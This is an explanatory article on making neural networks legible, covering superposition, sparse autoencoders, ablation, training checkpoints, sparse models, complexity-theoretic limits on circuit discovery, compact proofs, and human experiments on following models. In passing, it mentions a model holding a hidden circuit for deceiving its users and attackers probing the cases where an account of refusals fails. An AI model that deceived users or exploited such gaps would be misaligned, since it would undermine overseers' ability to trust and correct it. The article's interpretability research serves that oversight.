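# Making large neural networks legible to people through training checkpoints and complexity limits

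## What it means for a neural network to be legible

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large networks called transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their developers can print every number in the model but can't tell from the printout why it gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what the numbers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

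A network, or part of one, is legible if a person can describe what it does, predict its behaviour from that description, and confirm the description by intervening on the network. The last condition is especially important because a description can fit everything a network has done so far and still be wrong about how the network does it.

### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. With this rule, a neuron with incoming values 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3 puts out 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. If the second weight were −1.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would put out zero. The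 values the network computes from an input, such as the 0.7, are called activations and change with the input, while the weights, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends.

In a transformer, each token has a list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the list at a single token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

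Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Take a network with a single weight, *w*, that outputs *w* times its input. The training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6, and *w* starts at 2. The network outputs 4, so the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so raising *w* lowers the error. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope from *w*. If the fraction is 0.05, *w* goes from 2 to 2.4. The network now outputs 4.8, and the squared error drops to 1.44. Training a language model repeats this step for billions of weights at once, with fresh text each time, and the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that came next.

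Training doesn't assign a purpose to any weight. Any arrangement of weights that lowers the error is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result as a dense web of connections that nobody can easily decipher.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. The checkpoint from step 10,000, for example, is a complete working model that has had less training than the one from step 100,000. Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints along with the final one, so outsiders can run the same tests on the model at many stages of its training.

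### Features, circuits and superposition

A weight of −0.3 between two neurons means little to a reader who does not know what either neuron responds to. Interpretability researchers therefore look for larger units. One such unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is inside a quotation". The definition is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked with one they admitted was slightly circular, in which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing a feature must change the associated behaviour. They also point out that a network may represent concepts for which people have no words. If such concepts are common, they limit legibility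 even if the tools improve.

A circuit is a connected set of a model's parts that together carry out one behaviour. In the programming language Python, for example, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The parts of a model that detect the opening mark, carry its type forward and raise the probability of the matching mark form a circuit.

These units are hard to find because most neurons in large language models seem to respond to several unrelated things rather than stand for one feature. Elhage and colleagues, who observe this, attribute it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

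Two neurons can represent three features. For example, the features could be "inside a quotation", "in French" and "about chess". When a feature is present, it adds a pair of numbers to the two neurons' values: (1, 0) for quotation, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess. Drawn as arrows from the same starting point, these pairs point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the products and applies ReLU.

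| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out before ReLU (quotation, French, chess) | Read-out after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Quotation and French | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

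When one of the three features is present, its interference with the other two is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the network recovers the input perfectly, even with fewer neurons than features. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

Whether the three features should share two neurons depends on how often they occur together. If each is present in 1 input in 100, independently of the others, two or more will collide in about 3 inputs in 10,000. Reserving the two neurons for quotation and French would avoid those collisions but would miss chess in all 100 inputs in 10,000 where it appears. If each feature were present half the time, half of all inputs would contain a collision, and sharing would be a poor choice.

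Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind and found that they behave as the arithmetic suggests. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, where the columns of *W* are the features' arrows, and reconstructs *x* as ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*), where *b* is a learned offset (zero in the table). For three equally frequent and equally important features, the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement. They also gave a network five features of unequal importance and two neurons. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the interference stays in the output, and storing more features than neurons never helps.

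Neuron 1 in the table is hard for a person to interpret because it goes up for quotations and down for both French and chess, and no single phrase describes that pattern. Real models may differ from this toy model. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis because neurons with several meanings can have other causes. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that such neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

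### Recovering the units and testing them

If features are arrows spread across many neurons, a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, might find them. Researchers train it to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Given many pairs of values from the two neurons above, a successful autoencoder would learn the three arrows and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as "French, strength 1". Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ∑|*zᵢ*|, where *h* is the activations, *D* is the dictionary of arrows and *z* is the list of their strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training doesn't name the arrows, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each one and guess what they have in common.

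Both that guess and the arrow need to be tested. Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal part in the model. The standard test is ablation, which means removing a part by setting it to zero or to its average and seeing what changes. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the triangle wipes out the quotation feature and cuts the French and chess features from 1 to 0.75, so the neuron matters to all three. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else.

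Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model really computes. Suppose a model closes Python strings correctly in a collection of files where nearly every string uses single quotes. "It copies the opening quote" and "it always writes a single quote" both predict its output almost perfectly, but only one of them can be faithful. We could distinguish them by swapping the model's internal record of the opening quote and checking whether the closing quote changes. An explanation can also be partly faithful. According to Barez and colleagues, a published circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, in part because models often have redundant routes to the same output. They also complain that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

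### Three levels of legibility

People who disagree about whether neural networks are understandable often mean different things by "understandable". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separated several of these meanings, and two of its distinctions are still in use.

A model is legible at the whole-model level if a person can work through all of it. Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that someone could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Large networks are far too big for this. An ordinary model with a billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second, a single token would take more than thirty years. Size can make other kinds of models hard to follow too, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to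 follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case passes through ten.

A network is legible at the part level if a person can say what each part does. Lipton calls this decomposability and asks that every input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. It is the natural goal for large networks, which, like airliners, are too complex for anyone to hold in mind all at once. Intuitive explanations can mislead, however, because a weight that looks self-explanatory depends partly on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a simple model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

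Some later taxonomies nest these levels. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts every simulatable model as decomposable too. That seems too generous for neural networks. A schoolchild could correctly do all the arithmetic in the table above with the words "French" and "chess" blacked out, without knowing what either neuron was for. Hand calculation satisfies Lipton's test of simulatability, but legibility also requires an explanation of what the calculation does.

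At the behaviour level, a person can explain one chosen behaviour, such as closing quotation marks, but may understand nothing else about the model. Most work on circuits aims at this level. (Lipton's remaining category concerns the training algorithm, and a proof that training converges would make the weights no easier to understand.) Somebody has to choose which behaviour to explain, and the explanation won't reveal a mechanism that no one thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues argue that researchers would need something like a complete list of a model's features to show that it has no circuit for deceiving its users, and that requires legibility at the part level. Success on a chosen behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model is legible.

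### Two proposals

Both proposals act on training, where the tangle comes from.

One way to make a network legible is to study a series of checkpoints from its training, starting when the model has few abilities and simple internal structure, and follow each mechanism as it appears. Saphra argued in 2023, in work that Barez and colleagues summarise, that researchers who analyse only the final checkpoint may misjudge the function or origin of what they find. For this approach to work, people would have to be able to recognise the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. This takes work because the directions that represent features move during training, and a sparse autoencoder made for one checkpoint works less well on another. Crosscoders, which share one dictionary among several checkpoints, are an attempt to solve this problem. Researchers would also have to show that an account of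 how a mechanism formed is still faithful to the finished model, since an algorithm can persist while the parts that carry it out change. A hundred checkpoints of a billion-weight model contain a hundred billion numbers, so studying them should reveal something that the same effort spent on the final checkpoint would not.

The other proposal is to make the model simple enough to read by limiting its complexity during training, since ordinary training rewards low error but not legibility. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalizing the total size of the activations, but this raised the error. OpenAI instead limited the connections, training language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero. Almost no weights are zero in an ordinary, or dense, model. To succeed, this approach must produce circuits that are small and faithful under ablation, with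 evidence that the limit has removed complexity rather than moved it to a part of the model that nobody inspects. The model must also remain useful. Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss of performance because superposition in effect makes a model much larger than its neuron count. If the limited model performs too poorly to deploy, it can still serve as a guide to dense models, but its advocates must then show that the mechanisms people read in it are also at work in dense models.

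## Theoretical arguments on whether size prevents understanding

At one weight per second without a break, a person would take about 32 years to read a billion weights and about 32,000 years to read a trillion, so nobody will ever read a large network from end to end. But size alone does not show that a network cannot be understood, because a large object can have a short description. A multiplication table with 30,000 rows and 30,000 columns has 900 million entries, which would take more than 28 years to read at the same pace, yet one rule describes them all: each entry is its row number times its column number. Anyone who knows this rule can predict any entry and spot a misprint.

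### Long files and short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program of a line or two can produce the multiplication table. The shortest program for a record of a billion coin tosses is almost certainly about a billion bits long, because there are far more possible records than short programs. Fewer than one such record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

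A trained network presumably falls somewhere between the table and the coin tosses. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, as *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) points out, although researchers can approximate it for some kinds of model. Practical measures tend to give only an upper limit on it, because failing to find a shorter description doesn't prove that none exists. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds the length of the description of a model's structure to the length of the interpretations of its components, and proves that the shortest description of the resulting explanation is no longer than the sum.

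A short description of a network can also be useless to a reader. In principle, the training code, the training data and the random starting point determine a network's weights, and the code may fit on a page. But to predict what the network does from this description, a reader would have to train the network again. A short description is therefore not sufficient for legibility, though it may still be necessary.

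### Why a capable network may resist compression

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that what we would call meaningful understanding has so far required compactness, and that networks with broad abilities probably can't be made compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. They estimate that Go has 10^1600 reasonably probable games, and they describe its rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, without much success.

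The number of possible Go games is, by itself, weak evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have arbitrarily many positions, yet a short arithmetic rule gives perfect play for all of them. The stronger evidence is that nobody has found such a rule for Go.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger for tasks that depend on facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They argue that most of what a working model contains comes from the world, which is complicated.

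*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a short proof of a related limit. Suppose a model predicts perfectly, meaning the probability it gives to each output matches the true one. A complete and faithful explanation of the model would then also describe the part of the world it predicts, so the explanation can't be shorter than the shortest description of that part, whatever the model's size. But real models predict imperfectly, and the paper acknowledges that this simple argument establishes no clear relation between the length of an explanation and the quality of the predictions.

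Experiments with compression suggest that size is only part of the problem. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 weights. A person reading one weight a second could read that many in 28 hours, which fits within a working week, but Lillicrap and Kording say the compressed networks are still not understandable in any meaningful sense. They say much the same about small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

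They set a high standard for understanding, though. In their view, a useful description would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training it. Legibility requires less, just as a mechanic can understand a gearbox without being able to build a car. People can also explain one behaviour at a time, so an account of how a model closes quotation marks doesn't have to include what the model has learned about balloons. This reply works against the argument from length, provided that the network keeps the two reasonably separate.

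Another reply is that a network may contain a lot of repetition. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following any of its atoms, and perhaps networks allow similar summaries. Lillicrap and Kording discuss this analogy for brains and reject it for complicated tasks. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and bear traces of the animal's whole life. Whether a network can be summarized this way depends on how much its parts resemble one another. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, hundreds of neurons apply the same weights to different patches of the picture, so a reader who understands one of them understands them all. But the designers built in this repetition, and the weight count already reflects it because the file stores the shared weights only once. To make a network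 more legible than its weight count suggests, training would have to produce repetition among weights that were free to differ.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should focus on how networks and brains learn, since the learning rule and the architecture fit into a few equations. This advice is close in spirit to the study of checkpoints, but the learning rule is the same for a model that can play Go and one that can't, so researchers still have to find out what a particular model learned to explain it. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people will one day understand a trained ImageNet network or whether only some superhuman intelligence will.

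### Exact rules and lost exceptions

What a network learned can be translated into logical rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, note that even a set of rules that exactly describes a network may contain too many rules to understand. They therefore measured how much accuracy they lost by requiring simpler rules. Their rules have the form "this neuron is active if at least M of these N conditions hold". They based a rule's complexity on its length when every combination of M conditions is written out, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. Their search minimised *E* + *βC*, where *E* is the rate at which the rule disagrees with the network, *C* is the complexity (on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1) and *β* is the weight given to complexity.

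For one neuron in the first layer of a network that classified pictures of clothing, accepting slightly more error made the rule far shorter. The most complex rule shown required 5 of 13 conditions to hold and had an error of 0.025%, but it contains 6,435 conditions when written out in full. A rule requiring 3 of 4 conditions contains 12 when written out and had an error of 0.043%. A single condition had an error of 0.13%.

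In the networks' internal layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough, and they suggest that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method of explaining a network's internal logic. But in the final layer, which chooses the answer, rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often exceeded 99% accuracy. All these networks were small by today's standards, and the search considered only one form of rule. An internal layer with no simple rule in that form may have one in another, just as "any 5 of these 13" is a short rule but takes 6,435 conditions to write out in full.

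In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against the whole field because an explanation people can grasp would have to be far shorter than the model. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a model could be reduced by a factor of at least a billion, they suggest, it could probably have been far simpler in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

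Most technical knowledge would not fit within a one-paragraph limit. Engineers use manuals of thousands of pages by looking up the page they need, and an explanation of a model could take the same form. Each entry could be short without implying that the rest of the model was unnecessary.

Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a compressed explanation leaves out the cases in which a system is most likely to be dangerous. Explaining one behaviour at a time doesn't avoid this problem. An account of how a model refuses harmful requests could be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about a thousand requests in a million, and an attacker would look for those thousand. At a minimum, the reader needs to know how often the account fails, and preferably where.

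Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, like that of meteorologists who study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change what the model does. An account at that level could still be tested by prediction and intervention, so the approach departs less from legibility than the essay's title suggests. The essay also points to a decade of disappointing results, but Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, maintains that the number of success stories is rising fast.

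### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. In computational complexity theory, a problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a tractable method of finding one in every case. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

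Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this theory in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. Their models take a list of yes-or-no facts, such as the answers on a loan application, and return yes or no. They asked how hard it is to answer four questions about a decision. The linear models in the table add up weighted facts and compare the total with a threshold.

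| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* facts reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* of the facts guarantee it? | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete (intractable if P ≠ NP) |
| If we fix some facts, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete (a counting class, believed harder than NP) | #P-complete |

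The linear model shows why some of these questions are easy. Suppose an applicant gets 3 points for a steady job and 2 for savings, and needs 2 to be approved. An applicant with both has 5. To find the fewest changes that reverse the approval, we first remove the fact that adds the most points. Without the job, the total is 2 and the bank still approves. If we also remove the savings, the total is 0 and the bank refuses, so reversing the approval takes two changes. We never have to try combinations, because the points each fact adds don't depend on the other facts.

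In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − *x*) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is the logical operation NOT. A neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, which is AND. Such neurons can be combined into a network that outputs yes only for inputs that solve a given logical puzzle, such as making a school timetable without clashes. If the network outputs no for some input, checking whether any change to that input would produce a yes is the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution. A method that could do this quickly for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

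Barceló and colleagues also showed that the question about reversing a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given a further unproven assumption and a restriction on the precision of the weights. They don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The table gives a reason to be cautious about it, since finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to read.

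In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a network. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can find its smallest sufficient circuit by trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to work on every input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard under all five notions of approximation they considered. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output.

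Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a sufficient circuit along with one neuron that the circuit needs. If we delete neurons one at a time, the output is right at the start and wrong by the time none are left, so it must go wrong at some deletion. The neurons present just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit, and the circuit needs the deleted neuron. The rest of the circuit may include any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal. They argue that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time whenever the effect is small, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would help explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and why their quality varies so much between tasks.

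The distinction between one input and all inputs also matters for faithfulness. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder than finding one that works on known examples, so fast methods will tend to find circuits that may fail outside the test set.

These are all worst-case results. They imply that no fast method works on every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, but a network trained on ordinary text may be much easier to analyze. Programs that solve logical puzzles often do well in practice despite the same worst-case barrier, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into such puzzles and use those programs. They also allow that trained networks might have a helpful internal structure, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Theoretical work on the problem continues in papers such as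 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

The replies that help against the argument from length help less here. Dividing the model into behaviours doesn't make the search for the smallest circuit tractable, because the search is hard even for one behaviour on one input. Machine readers don't get around this either, because the theorems limit what any computer can do, including a superhuman AI. The search could be easier if the network has regular structure to exploit, or if people accept circuits with some useless parts.

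### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The arguments so far lack a way to score a particular explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it performs well without checking every case. They tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of *K* numbers.

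Suppose a model's input is four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is as long as it could be and requires no understanding of the model. Now suppose we have worked out that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. We can then check how strongly the head favours the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and assume the worst about everything else in the input. This proof is much shorter, but its bound on accuracy is looser because we count as possible errors some inputs that the model gets right. We might prove 90% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 99.9%.

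By this measure, an explanation is better if it leads to a shorter proof of the same bound or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, assessed the length and tightness of each, and checked that the proofs transferred across 151 training runs from different random starts and four values of *K*.

This method addresses the objection about exceptions because the gap between the bound and the model's true performance shows how much the explanation leaves out. It also gives machines a target when they search for explanations. The Topos Institute's slides on the project, *Compact Proofs* (2024), ask whether we could build a trustworthy automated search for explanations of models if very capable AI arrived tomorrow. With a proof, we could check the machine's work without trusting the machine. But a computer might write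 a short proof that no person can follow, which would verify the model without making it legible.

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is what they call compounding structureless errors. A trained weight matrix usually consists of a pattern that we can explain plus small deviations that we can't. If 100 deviations of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that doesn't examine them one by one has to allow for them all having the same sign, which would give a total of 1. Later layers can then magnify this worst-case error. Examining each deviation would keep the bound tight, but it would also bring the proof closer to the length of the brute-force one.

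*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), published in June, addresses the other practical problem, that people had to write each proof by hand for each model and task. It shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder that has a single dictionary for all of a model's layers. The procedure bounds the difference between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer. If the bound at one layer is ε, the bound at the next is *K*ε plus a new error, where *K* is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference (unrelated to the *K* numbers above). With *K* = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at each layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and more than 10 after ten, which is too loose to exclude anything.

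Part of each new error comes from features that interact. If only one feature acted on each neuron at a time, we could calculate each feature's effect separately and add up the results. But when several features act on the same neuron, ReLU combines them in a way that this sum doesn't capture. The paper measures this interaction and adds a penalty for it to the crosscoder's training. The main test used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its full reconstruction's performance in the layer they report, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

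The paper achieves a useful bound only within single MLP layers, not for a whole model. Its formula doesn't yet cover attention, and the errors are too large. This is discouraging because the model is small enough for a person to read its weights in about a year.

Language models might help people read a large network by describing its features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each of the crosscoder's 1,536 features from examples of text that activated the feature. It then used the descriptions to judge whether new examples would activate the same features. For the penalised crosscoder, it recognised 88% of the examples that did and rejected 92% of those that didn't, about the same as for the ordinary crosscoder. At five seconds each, a person could read all 1,536 descriptions in a little over two hours. But GPT-4o both wrote and tested the descriptions, and the test shows only that a description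 predicts when a feature is active. Showing what the feature does would require ablation.

### Theory and the models that exist

None of these theorems applies to any particular model in use. Proving that a given language model has no short description would require ruling out every short program that might produce it, and there is no general procedure for doing that. A proof that circuits are hard to find in the worst network of the same size doesn't show that they are hard to find in that model. It is easier to show that a behaviour can be explained, because one good explanation is enough. Circuits found in real models are therefore more direct evidence than any result about networks in general. Training can also lower the upper limit on a model's description length, since a model with mostly zero weights takes fewer bits to specify.

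The theory also doesn't account for human readers. It measures symbols, proof steps and computing time, which don't show whether a person would prefer twelve plain conditions or one equivalent compact formula. We have to test people to learn how much of either they can follow before making mistakes.

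## Experiments on how much complexity human readers can follow

A direct way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the share of new cases people predict correctly with the explanation minus the share they predict correctly without it. If people correctly predict 60% of a model's answers without an explanation and 85% with one, the explanation's utility is 25 percentage points. The main controlled experiments on complexity, from 2018 to 2023, used simpler measures, such as accuracy or the time people took. All of them used models far smaller than today's language models.

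### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people could work through a whole model, the most demanding level of legibility. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition test and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer of three neurons. The models took two to five inputs and answered yes or no.

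Participants first computed the model's answer for one input. For the regression and the network, they worked through the arithmetic line by line on a worksheet. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier work but did not get a blank worksheet. On each question, they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

| Model | Computed the answer correctly | Gave the right answer after a small change | Both |
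|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the network is not reliably better than guessing. If everyone who got lost guessed at random, even the 60% means that only about a fifth of the participants worked out the network's answer, compared with just over half for the tree. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect this gap, because a computer can run any of these models almost instantly. People probably find it easier to compare two numbers than to multiply decimals.

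Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a given input. In one of their trees, one input requires 17 operations and another requires 32 because it ends up on a deeper branch. Participants took longer as the count rose, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model, but participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than half an hour on one. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. They caution that only the networks had counts that high, so the cause could be the kind of model rather than the count. A language model with a billion weights performs roughly ten million times as many operations for each token as the 100 they suggest.

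### What slows readers down

People rarely need to run a whole model, and a written explanation can be much shorter than the model it describes. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which features make such explanations hard to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. They recruited 900 people across six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop partway through for several minutes.

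They estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Addition to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. The effect of concepts was statistically clear in both settings. The effects of lines and terms were clear in only one, and the effect of repetition was clear in neither.

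Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time, possibly because they had to look in two places instead of one. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to be easier to use. Sparse autoencoders give the reader a large dictionary of unfamiliar concepts, so a circuit diagram with ten such features may take much longer to follow than readers would expect from its size. But the participants had only just seen their concepts, and the experiment didn't test whether the delay shrinks with practice, as it presumably would for a researcher who uses the same features every day.

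None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. In pilot studies, time pressure made accuracy much worse. The longest set of rules had ten lines, plus any definitions, so the experiment doesn't show how long an explanation can get before careful readers begin to fail. Participants found it harder to say whether a change would matter than to make a simple prediction, taking 9 to 21 seconds longer and getting more answers wrong.

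### Visible workings and missed mistakes

In the experiments by Slack and Lage, participants had to use the model or the rules to answer at all. In practice, people often see a model's output along with some account of how it works, and have to decide whether to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this situation in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but the model used either two or eight inputs, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-input formula was

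price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

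People who understood the model better didn't make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two-input model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who used an eight-input model whose formula was hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had copied the model's predicted price.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula's workings gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. These effects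 are small, but they run against the usual argument for transparency. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known sale price. People without a model estimated that price more accurately than people with one.

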